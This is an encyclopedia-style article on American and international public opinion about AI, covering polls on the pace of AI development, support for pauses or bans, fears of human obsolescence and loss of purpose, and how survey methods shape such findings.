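# Public attitudes toward human obsolescence and the pace of AI development

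## What it means to ask whether people fear becoming obsolete

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence means a state in which machines do nearly everything people do at least as well, so nobody needs people to do it. Pollsters have begun to ask the public about this prospect. They also ask about the pace of AI development, and most Americans are uneasy about both. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in September 2026 that AI was developing too quickly. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a May 2026 Elon University survey in which 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

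The two numbers match by coincidence. The match is not evidence of a link, since different people answered the two questions. Even if the same people had answered both questions with these results, the share holding both views could have been anywhere from 28% to 64%.

A person could be safe, healthy and comfortably off in a world that machines run and still object to it. Fear of injury or lost pay is an obvious reason to want to slow down a technology, but it would not explain this objection. The objection would reflect a relevance preference, which is a wish that humans keep a needed, respected or deciding role, separate from any wish for safety or income.

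### Four losses inside one word

"Obsolescence" covers at least four things a person might mind losing.

- Being useful: other people depend on what you do and would notice if you stopped.
- Being respected: you have standing in the eyes of others, for yourself or as a member of some group. The group can be as large as the human species.
- Holding particular roles, such as judge, nurse, priest or novelist. Someone may want a human in the role even when a machine would perform better.
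- Deciding the future: people, between them, settle what happens next, including how much to hand over to machines.

A person can suffer one of these losses without the others. A retired judge can remain respected after the courts stop needing her, while a night cleaner can be indispensable but get little respect. Computers overtook the best chess players in the 1990s, yet people still play professionally and others pay to watch. A whole population could stop working and still vote on what the machines should do. The remedies also differ, since volunteering might give a displaced worker a way to be useful but would give her no say in where AI is heading.

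### A truck driver's three possible objections

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, quoted Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota. His main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock.

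A truck driver might object to self-driving trucks because they could crash into his neighbors. A good enough safety record ought to end that fear of physical harm. If he objects because he would lose his wages, a guaranteed check for the same amount ought to end that objection. But even if the trucks are safer than he ever was and the check arrives every month, he may still wish they had stayed off the road. He might miss being the one who gets the freight through in a blizzard, mind how the town now looks at him, think a person belongs in the cab, or resent that nobody consulted people like him. Each of these is a relevance preference and corresponds to one of the four losses.

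The motives can also conflict. If self-driving trucks crash less than human drivers do, truck drivers who care about safety have reason to want them sooner, but they may also want a delay to protect their wages and their pride in the work.

Theusch's own remark does not show which motive he had. Losing a job means losing wages and often much else, so a poll that finds people worried about jobs does not show whether they fear losing income or relevance. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) tried to separate the two by asking 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India whether they would leave their current role for a guaranteed income. A majority would leave for an income equal to their salary, while one fifth would stay even if offered up to 120% of it. The answers are hypothetical, and Google DeepMind, an AI developer with which Jacobs is affiliated,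 supported the survey. The one fifth may also understate how many people would mind becoming obsolete, because someone who takes the money and quits can still find another way to be needed, which an obsolete person could not do.

Losing the ability to decide the future is the loss hardest to separate from harm. Many people presumably want humans in charge because they expect machines in charge to be dangerous, which is a concern about safety. They want humans to stay relevant for its own sake only if they would still want humans in charge after being convinced that machines would govern well.

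### How the worry entered public argument

Technological disruption has often led to political conflict, as Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) note in a survey experiment on why AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue. The best-known early examples are from England, where textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machinery in the 1810s and farm laborers broke threshing machines in the riots of 1830. In their review of the polling literature, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point AI researchers to work by the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth on labor-saving technology and unrest in that period. The machine-breakers' livelihoods were plainly at stake, though a skilled man's standing also depended on his trade.

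Twentieth-century writers began to imagine a world in which the income problem was solved. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that economic growth would end scarcity within a century and leave people to work out what to do with their freedom. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, warned President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income. The committee proposed a guaranteed income for everyone, which would have replaced the truck driver's pay but not anything else he might miss about his job.

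In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The signatories, including many AI researchers, asked whether people should automate away all jobs, even fulfilling ones, and build nonhuman minds that might make humans obsolete and replace them. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* announced a statement about the risk of extinction rather than obsolescence, though the release included "disempowerment" in a list of more immediate risks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose preamble lists concerns raised by the pursuit of AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The list starts with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment",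 continues through losses of freedom, dignity and control, and ends with possible extinction.

The signatories were an unusual mix. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), named the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry, who wanted AI to "serve humanity, not replace it". The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that two prominent Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, also signed. Euronews (2025) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had not signed, though both had warned about such systems. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* put the early count at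 more than 2,000. The statement's page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

The signatories asked for something narrower than the preamble's list of concerns. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports going ahead. A system could meet the first condition and still leave everyone with nothing useful to do. Objections about usefulness, respect or roles can affect the prohibition only through the second condition. A person may therefore sign solely out of concern for safety or solely out of fear of becoming irrelevant, and we can't tell which from the signature.

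*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a later text, goes further into roles. As it appears on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, it begins with humans being replaced "as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs and in decision-making. Caregivers and companions often earn nothing, so the complaint cannot be only about lost income. The endorsers shown on the declaration's site include two unions with members' jobs to protect, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as the Congress of Christian Leaders.

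### Who answers a survey

Unlike petitions, which count only the people who choose to sign, surveys try to describe a whole population. How well they do so depends first on how the pollster finds respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, typically through an online panel that rewards them for answering. Pollsters can make either kind look representative by setting quotas or weighting the answers afterward, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. This does not guarantee that it also matches the population's opinions.

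Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares the two kinds of survey sample directly. In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, almost 30,000 adults in all, and checked the results against 28 benchmarks from government data. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples, rising to 11.2 for opt-in respondents under 30. Much of this error seemed to come from "bogus respondents" who answer yes whatever the question is. In the opt-in samples, 8% of people said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, against 1% to 2% in the panels. Pew tested matters of fact and behavior, such as smoking and voting. There is no government benchmark for how people feel about being replaced, so an opt-in poll on that subject could be badly off without anyone noticing.

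Few studies of AI opinion use probability samples. Dreksler and colleagues had sampling data for 112 such studies from 2014 to 2023. Of these, 18% used a probability sample, and another 43% recruited online without quotas or adjustments.

The margin of error measures something smaller than people tend to assume. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

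1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin of error is about 3 points. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges built this way would contain the true figure. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people, for which the formula gives 2.1 points, but the published margin is 2.9 because weighting reduces precision somewhat. In a subgroup of 250 people the formula gives 6 points, so small differences between, say, young men and young women usually mean little. The margin covers only random sampling error, not errors caused by a slanted question or by volunteers who differ from everyone else.

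### What the questions do to the answers

Many surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns that this is more common among less educated and less informed respondents. Acquiescence inflates agreement and can also make unrelated opinions appear related. If a tenth of a sample agrees with everything, those people will agree both that AI threatens their purpose and that the government should slow it down. The two opinions will then appear related in the full sample even if they are unrelated among everyone else.

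Pew's preferred alternative is a forced choice, in which respondents pick between two opposed statements. Rainie and Anderson used this format. It prevents respondents from simply agreeing with whatever they are asked, but it has no option for people whose views fall in between, and the two statements may differ in more ways than the writer intended. In the Elon question's pessimistic option, AI replaced humans in "most tasks", while in the optimistic one it freed them from "most routine tasks". A person could consistently believe both statements because they describe different futures.

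People also make up answers on the spot. Dreksler and colleagues cite an Ipsos poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician who did not exist. A "don't know" option lets people avoid guessing, but only 11% of the questions in the AI survey database they used had one. When Pew Research Center asked about the pace of AI in February 2026 and allowed "not sure", 16% chose it (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Obsolescence is a more remote subject than the pace of AI, and Boffa and colleagues found limited public knowledge of AI and automation among their 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy, so some answers about a world without human work must be improvised.

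Answers that people make up on the spot depend on how the question is worded, so a finding that holds across several wordings is more trustworthy than any single percentage. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of US adults expected AI to do more good than harm. A Monmouth University poll a few months earlier had put the figure at 9%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answer options, though Rethink Priorities could not be sure that this explained the gap. Support for a pause in AI research varied much less with wording, at 51% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 58% to 61% in YouGov's.

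Open-ended questions, which people answer in their own words, show what comes to mind without prompting. After the 2008 election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of options, 58% chose it; with no list, 35% named it. An open-ended question about AI therefore guards against suggesting the idea of obsolescence to respondents. But it will miss people who feel the loss and have no ready word for it, and an answer of "jobs" would still have Theusch's ambiguity.

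None of these formats shows why people want a slowdown, so researchers need experiments to find out. In the simplest kind, they randomly split a sample in half and give each half a different version of a question. The halves are alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the wording. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents might choose between two imagined futures that vary at random in how safe AI is, how much income people have, who does the caring work and who makes the final decisions. If people picked futures with human decision-makers 58% of the time and futures without them 46% of the time (invented figures), human decision-making would raise a future's chance of being picked by 12 percentage points, averaged over every level of safety and income.

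That design comes closest to testing the original puzzle's objector, who is safe and well paid. But respondents may not believe that the machines are perfectly safe, and those who don't may choose the human-run future out of fear, which the researcher would record as a preference for relevance. The choices are also hypothetical, and an average of 12 points could reflect mild feelings across the whole sample or very strong ones in a minority.

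## How fast people want AI to develop

A pace preference is a person's view on whether AI development should speed up, continue at its current pace, slow down, pause or stop. Most pollsters ask about only one or two of these options, so describing what the public wants requires combining polls that differ in wording, sample and date.

The AP-NORC poll behind the 64% figure used a probability sample of 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC at the University of Chicago maintains. They answered online or by phone, and Labow gives the dates as September 24 to 28, 2026. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a reprint of the Associated Press story, has the full split: 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

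Other pollsters got similar answers to similar questions. In January, 59% of voters in a Fox News poll answered "too quickly", according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, 71% of respondents in a YouGov poll (2026) answered "too fast".

| Poll, 2026 | Source | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
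| Fox News, January | RealClearPolling | 59 | 33 | 6 | – |
| Pew, February | Pew Research Center | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Economist/YouGov, May | YouGov | 71 | 27 | 2 | – |
| AP-NORC, September | Fortune | 64 | 27 | 8 | – |

Unlike AP-NORC's poll, Pew's offered a "not sure" option. The share saying "too fast" is almost the same in both polls, but the other two answers together are 14 points lower in Pew's. If the polls are comparable, people with no real opinion mostly say the pace is fine when they have to choose an answer, and guessing does not explain the "too fast" majority. The polls were seven months apart, so this is only a rough test.

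Respondents who said AI was developing "too fast" also had to decide for themselves what it was too fast for. RealClearPolling took the Fox result to mean too fast for the government to regulate properly, and only 36% of respondents had confidence in the government's ability to do that. People who meant this might be as satisfied with faster regulation as with slower AI development. Others may have meant that they personally can't keep up. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans found the pace faster than they had expected, but people who are enthusiastic about AI could also give that answer.

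A September 2026 CBS News poll, published as *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about scientific advances, which gives them a reason not to want a complete halt.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave high ratings to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

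The top two goals best fit a relevance preference, but worry about pay and safety could produce the same ratings. One person can raise several of these concerns. In one short interview, Ron Theusch, the truck driver who feared for his job, also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and then told the reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

### Slow down, pause or ban

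Some pollsters give respondents an argument for each side before asking how fast AI should develop. In January 2024, the polling company Verasight told 1,000 adults that some people want to speed AI up because it will improve lives and make economies richer, while others want to slow it down because it "poses safety risks and could disrupt workers' livelihoods". Respondents then placed themselves on a seven-point scale. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% chose the slower side, 24% the faster side and 29% the midpoint. About a quarter chose the "slow down" end of the scale, and a tenth chose the opposite end.

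Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a much more lopsided result from a Harris poll. In that poll, 77% said companies should take their time and get AI right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that meant making mistakes. The two answers add up to 100%, so respondents had no middle option. If we drop Verasight's middle group, its result becomes 66% to 34%, which closes nearly two thirds of the gap with Harris. The rest could come from the 16 months between the polls or from Harris's wording, which favored the slow option by linking it to getting AI right and the fast option to mistakes.

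The usual political argument for speed is that China will otherwise pull ahead, and President Trump has used it to resist a slowdown. When a Fox News poll included this argument in a question in December 2025, about eight in ten voters still preferred a careful approach, and about two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Nearly half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China highly important, so many people apparently care about the rivalry without thinking it calls for haste. The word "careful" is appealing, though, and a voter could believe that the United States can be both careful and fast.

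Some polls have asked about a pause, which is a more definite proposal than slower development. In spring 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the polling company YouGov asked about the idea in three ways. Support ranged from 58% to 61% and opposition from 19% to 23%. Rethink Priorities suspected that some of this support came from cues in the questions. For example, one of YouGov's versions mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. In its own question, Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" leaders had signed and added a short statement of other technology leaders' opposing view. It estimated 51% support and 25% opposition, with 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

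The more neutral wording may explain the lower support, as Rethink Priorities suggested, but one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition, and 60% of respondents to that version still backed a pause. The samples also differed. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 people through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and adjusted the results to match the US population. People who do online tasks for money may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, and such an adjustment would not remove that difference. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version.

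Much of the support was probably shallow. In the same Rethink Priorities poll, 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Even if the other 28% all supported the pause, at least 23 of the 51 percentage points of support came from people who seldom worried about AI. Supporters were more likely to expect AI to do harm overall and to think it might cause human extinction within 50 years. Rethink Priorities noted that "harm" may have been a catch-all, so respondents who dreaded becoming useless could have counted that as harm.

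Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulating AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It asked about a ban on AI more powerful than today's that would last until research proves such systems safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

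So most people who picked the ban in the first case seem to have done so because it was the only protection offered. The standards option included guardrails against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control, so voters may have felt it gave them the safety of a ban with fewer drawbacks. Opposition to local data centers fell less, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from data centers with no AI rules to data centers with guardrails, even though these guardrails included retraining for workers.

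Nearly every pause or ban in these polls has a built-in end. The open letter's pause was to last six months. The AI Policy Institute's ban would end once AI was proven safe, as would the immediate pause that just under two thirds of Americans supported in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such measures. Conditional opponents of the technology would drop their objection once a condition like this was met, while unconditional opponents would object regardless of any evidence that it was safe.

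Someone who mainly fears being unnecessary has a reason to oppose AI unconditionally, but would probably also support a pause until AI is safe. Support for a pause is therefore ambiguous about motive, as is signing the superintelligence statement. The reasons given in the poll questions don't help separate the motives either. Verasight cited safety and livelihoods, Harris cited mistakes, and neither mentioned purpose or standing.

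### From 2018 to 2026

Americans were more welcoming of AI in 2018, when the research organization GovAI asked a sample of them how strongly they supported or opposed developing it. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% supported it and 22% opposed it, while 28% took neither side and 10% didn't know. Respondents had first read a definition of AI and five examples of its use, picked at random from a list of 14. Examples such as translation and disease diagnosis may have raised support a little. Even then, 82% of respondents agreed that AI and robots require careful management.

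No pollster has asked the same question about pace regularly since then. The closest is a question about mood that Pew has asked every year since 2021, on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) give the full series in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The share more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when 3,488 adults answered, while the share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

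Almost all of that rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT became famous and the figure went from 38% to 52%. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, although AI systems have become far more capable. Within age groups, however, concern has changed a lot.

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
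| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Since 2023, concern about AI has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Job fears may explain some of the rise among the young. McClain and Park also found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But that share also rose slightly among people aged 50 to 64, from 69% to 72%, while their concern about AI fell by nine points. Expecting AI to take jobs therefore doesn't reliably make a group more worried about AI. Many of the older group may expect to retire before job losses affect them, or they may have got used to the technology.

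Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, with young adults' views worsening most in the last year. Gallup and Pew both found young people becoming warier, but their results differ for the public as a whole in 2024 and 2025, when Gallup recorded a clear improvement in attitudes and Pew recorded hardly any change. People can apparently come to see more good in AI while remaining more concerned than excited about it, which is a reason not to treat either series as a measure of how many people want a slowdown.

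Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults used chatbots daily, even though more people expected AI to affect them negatively than positively.

### Age, party and sex

It is hard to say which age group most wants AI to slow down, because polls conflict. In the AP-NORC poll, as reprinted by Fortune, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over. Younger adults were slightly less troubled in YouGov (2026), a poll from around the start of June, in which 28% of adults under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18% of older adults. The AI Policy Institute found a much larger age gap in the same direction, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over.

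The polls may disagree about age partly because they sample differently. Young people are about as worried as older people, or more so, in polls by AP-NORC and Pew, which use probability panels, but they are calmer in polls by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, which use opt-in panels. Pew's accuracy test found that opt-in samples were least accurate for adults under 30, so the probability samples deserve more trust on this point. The AI Policy Institute also interviewed only likely voters, and young people who vote may differ from those who don't.

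Democrats have clearly become more wary of AI development relative to Republicans since 2018, though the three results below come from different questions. In 2018, Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans were, with other traits held constant. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause. Labow reports that by September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast".

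It is less clear why the parties have diverged. Labow found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to human control and to protecting workers, so neither goal obviously explains the gap. They differed more over environmental harm, which Democrats rated higher, and competition with other countries, which Republicans rated higher. Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may also have given voters a party position to follow. YouGov's May poll found a gap of only nine points, and in June the AI Policy Institute found Democrats and Republicans within six points of each other on its main safety proposals, such as an off switch for the most powerful systems. The gap may therefore have widened during the midterm campaign, though differences in the polls' samples and wording could also explain the results.

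A majority of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. Any explanation of why people want to slow AI down has to apply to both parties, including the many Republicans who disagree with the president about the pace.

Women are consistently warier of AI than men. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women were more concerned than excited, compared with 47% of men. In the Rethink Priorities poll, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. GovAI found a similar gender difference in 2018, and a large difference by education. Among people with a high school degree or less, 29% supported developing AI, compared with 57% of those with a four-year college degree. Support was 26 points lower among people with household incomes under $30,000 than among those with incomes above $100,000.

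GovAI suggested that groups whose jobs were easier to automate might be less keen on AI, and cited research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that found these groups included women, low earners and less educated people. It also noted that American women were more wary than men of genetically modified food, nuclear power and fracking. None of those threatens to replace women at work, so much of the difference between the sexes in attitudes to AI may come from general caution about technological risk.

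In 2023, Rethink Priorities also found that women and older adults were the most doubtful that AI would become more intelligent than people, yet the most supportive of a pause. This fits poorly with the idea that fear of being outclassed drives support for a pause. However, these are group averages, and within each group the people who expected AI to overtake them might still have been the most supportive. AI could also make a particular person unnecessary without being more intelligent than people in general.

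### Other countries

International surveys rarely include questions about how fast people want AI to develop. They cover how people feel about AI or what they expect from it, and the answers vary widely. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, combining US data with interviews of 28,333 adults elsewhere, conducted between January and April 2025. In South Korea, 16% were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 50% in Pew's US series that year. No more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited, and many of those who weren't mainly concerned had mixed feelings.

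Differences in survey method may explain some of the contrast with the United States. Pew interviewed people in the other countries by telephone or face to face, whereas most of its American panel answers online, and people tend to give slightly more positive answers to an interviewer. That effect could hardly produce a gap of 34 points. A nine-country YouGov study also found people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States more negative about AI's impact so far than people in the Western European countries it covered, so American negativity seems to be partly a pattern across English-speaking countries.

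Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), part of an annual index of AI trends, ranks Southeast Asia among the most hopeful parts of the world. More than four in five Indonesians, Malaysians, Singaporeans and Thais in the survey expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, though people who dread that change could also expect it. The survey behind the index also asked people in over 30 countries whether they agreed with eight statements, some hopeful and some anxious. Agreement was very high in Indonesia and among the lowest in Japan. People in some cultures agree more readily with survey statements, which could explain some of the apparent optimism.

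In the most recent large survey, from June 2026, the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Japan, Nigeria and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. People who rank AI as a top concern don't necessarily want to slow it down, and a government might respond to the same worry by trying to catch up.

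The closest available international comparison of support for caution comes from surveys in 2017 and 2018. In 2018, GovAI asked Americans whether AI and robots require careful management, copying the question from a 2017 survey of the European Union. Agreement averaged 88% in the EU and was 82% in the United States, which ranked near the bottom of the list partly because so many Americans said they didn't know. This suggests Europeans wanted at least as much caution as Americans did, although later surveys found several European publics less pessimistic about AI's effects.

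## Purpose, usefulness and the meaning of work

Most of the polling on AI and people's sense of purpose comes from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which has reported three national surveys on the subject, one in 2025 and two in 2026. The questions changed each time, so the results don't form a trend, but comparing them shows how much responses depend on the answer choices.

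### Twelve human capacities

In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked 1,005 adults from a probability panel how they thought living with advanced AI would change 12 human capacities by 2035.

| Expected change by 2035 (%) | More negative | More positive | Equal | Little or none | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55 | 9 | 19 | 6 | 10 |
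| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 53 | 14 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| Metacognition (thinking about thinking) | 53 | 10 | 19 | 5 | 13 |
| Ability to act independently | 49 | 11 | 23 | 6 | 12 |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 49 | 8 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48 | 16 | 22 | 4 | 10 |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 45 | 17 | 23 | 4 | 11 |
| Confidence in their own abilities | 43 | 17 | 22 | 6 | 12 |
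| Mental well-being | 42 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 14 |
| Identity, meaning and purpose in life | 42 | 9 | 25 | 10 | 13 |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 41 | 9 | 26 | 10 | 15 |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 38 | 24 | 23 | 5 | 11 |

Pessimists outnumbered optimists on every item, but purpose ranked near the bottom for pessimism, level with mental well-being and ahead of only trust and curiosity. People worried more about how well humans would think and get along than about whether they would have a purpose. When asked about purpose, 48% expected an even mix of good and bad, expected little change or didn't know.

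The Imagining the Digital Future Center had asked technology experts the same questions six months earlier, and they were about as worried about purpose as the public. It also found that people with more formal education were more likely to expect harm to human capacities. But in GovAI's 2018 survey, college graduates were much more supportive of developing AI than other people were. Graduates may have changed their minds since, or they may support the technology and still worry about its effects on people.

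### A choice with no middle

In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson asked respondents to choose between two statements about AI. Sixty-four percent chose the statement that AI would "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by replacing humans in most tasks, while the other 36% chose the one that said it would free people from most routine tasks and so let them "find greater purpose and meaning in life".

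Rainie and Anderson attribute the 64% to US adults, but the footers of their report describe a survey of "U.S. adult LLM users", meaning people who use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The sample had 1,505 adults, of whom 1,163 were users. The footers are probably wrong, because the same footer appears on a page reporting that 65% of adults had used a chatbot in the past week, which makes sense only if non-users answered too. Even if only users had answered, the result would probably not have changed much. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's October report, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), recent chatbot users were only four points less likely than adults in general to agree with a similar statement about purpose.

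The lack of a middle answer matters more, because many people choose one when they can. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 35% of adults expected AI's impact on the United States to be equally positive and negative. Rainie and Anderson's own survey also asked how confident respondents were that people would keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances. 46% were not confident and 15% were, which leaves 39% in between. If everyone with a clear answer chose the matching statement in the forced choice, the people in between split almost evenly, with 18 points going to the pessimistic statement and 21 to the optimistic one.

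The forced-choice format raised the pessimists' share from 46% to a majority, but pessimists also led without it. Their lead was 31 points on the confidence question, 28 points in the forced choice, and 33 points on the purpose item in July 2025. A lead of about 30 points is a safer summary of these surveys than "two thirds of Americans".

It is less certain that people were thinking about purpose when they answered. In June 2026, Ipsos (2026) gave 1,533 adults a similar choice about AI at work. The gloomy statement mentioned lost jobs and pressure to produce more, but not purpose or meaning, and 67% chose it. The cheerful statement, about less repetition and more challenging tasks, was chosen by 30%. Someone who dislikes where AI is heading would pick the gloomy statement in both polls, so many of the 64% may have been reporting a general mood.

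Few chatbot users feel useless yet. In the May survey, 7% of them said that thinking about AI made them feel obsolete always or very often, and 5% said useless, while 45% said curious. More said AI had improved their self-confidence (37%) than said it had worsened it (7%). Users could give these answers and still be pessimistic about the future, because most of them presumably still had plenty to do. The figures also exclude anyone who avoids chatbots because AI makes them feel unwanted.

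### What workers say they get from work

For the October report, the center asked about work more directly. Among workers, 70% said paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, 64% to their personal identity, and 81% to their role in the family. For many people that family role is to earn money, so the 81% figure doesn't separate income from other reasons work matters.

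Among workers who used chatbots on the job, 46% said doing the job better was an extremely or very important reason for using them, compared with 22% who said the same of the prospect of a raise or promotion.

The report's main finding on purpose is that 65% of adults agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. This finding is weaker than it looks. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the figure. The statement is also only about what would happen if work became less meaningful, so a person could agree with it and still expect AI to make work more interesting.

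Sixty-two percent of respondents thought most available jobs would be dull and unfulfilling, and 68% thought most would pay too little for a decent lifestyle. Opinion was much more balanced on whether AI would make it easier or harder for workers to live meaningful lives five years from now, with 34% of all adults saying harder and 26% saying easier.

The lead is only eight points, which may be partly because the question covered a short period and people might expect the worst to come later. The question was also about workers, whereas the May statement described AI replacing humans in most tasks. Americans may be fairly relaxed about working with AI but much gloomier about being replaced by it. If so, polls about "AI and work" will get very different results depending on which one they describe.

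### Fears from a list

The largest survey of American fears about AI comes from Anthropic (2026), the developer of the chatbot Claude. YouGov recruited the 51,993 respondents, aged 16 and over, from its online panel in November and December 2025. The margin of error is only 0.6 points, but the sample was opt-in.

Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged the ones that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, at 64%, followed by losing the ability to think independently, at 56%, and misinformation, at 52%. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", the second of five levels, so these figures include many people who were only mildly worried.

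AI "going rogue" came far behind, the lowest of all the harms. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports 27% from Anthropic's chart; Anthropic's text doesn't state the number. The result may be out of date, because by September 2026 most Americans in the CBS News poll were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although CBS asked a different question.

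People seem to fear losing their ability to think, as they do the separate loss of their usefulness, mainly as something that lies ahead. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependence expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry, which suggests that the worried group depended on AI less. Many of them may have been thinking of their children, their students or society as a whole.

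People who used AI at work every day were also less likely to worry about job loss than people who didn't use it at all (54% compared with 70%). Using AI may reassure people, or those who are already worried may avoid it.

### Fears in people's own words

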